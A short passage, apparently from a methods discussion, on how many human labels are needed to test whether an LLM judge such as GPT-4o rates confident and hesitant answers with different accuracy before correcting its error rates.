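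A smaller study could first test whether the judge treats confident and hesitant answers differently. To detect a gap as large as GPT-4o's (91.2% against 73.7%) four times out of five, people would need to find about 70 correct answers in each of these two broad groups, which takes about 220 labels per dataset at the accuracies in the example. If the test shows a clear gap, the researcher can correct the two groups separately. Otherwise, one pair of error rates per dataset is a reasonable approximation, although a test of this size could miss a smaller gap.
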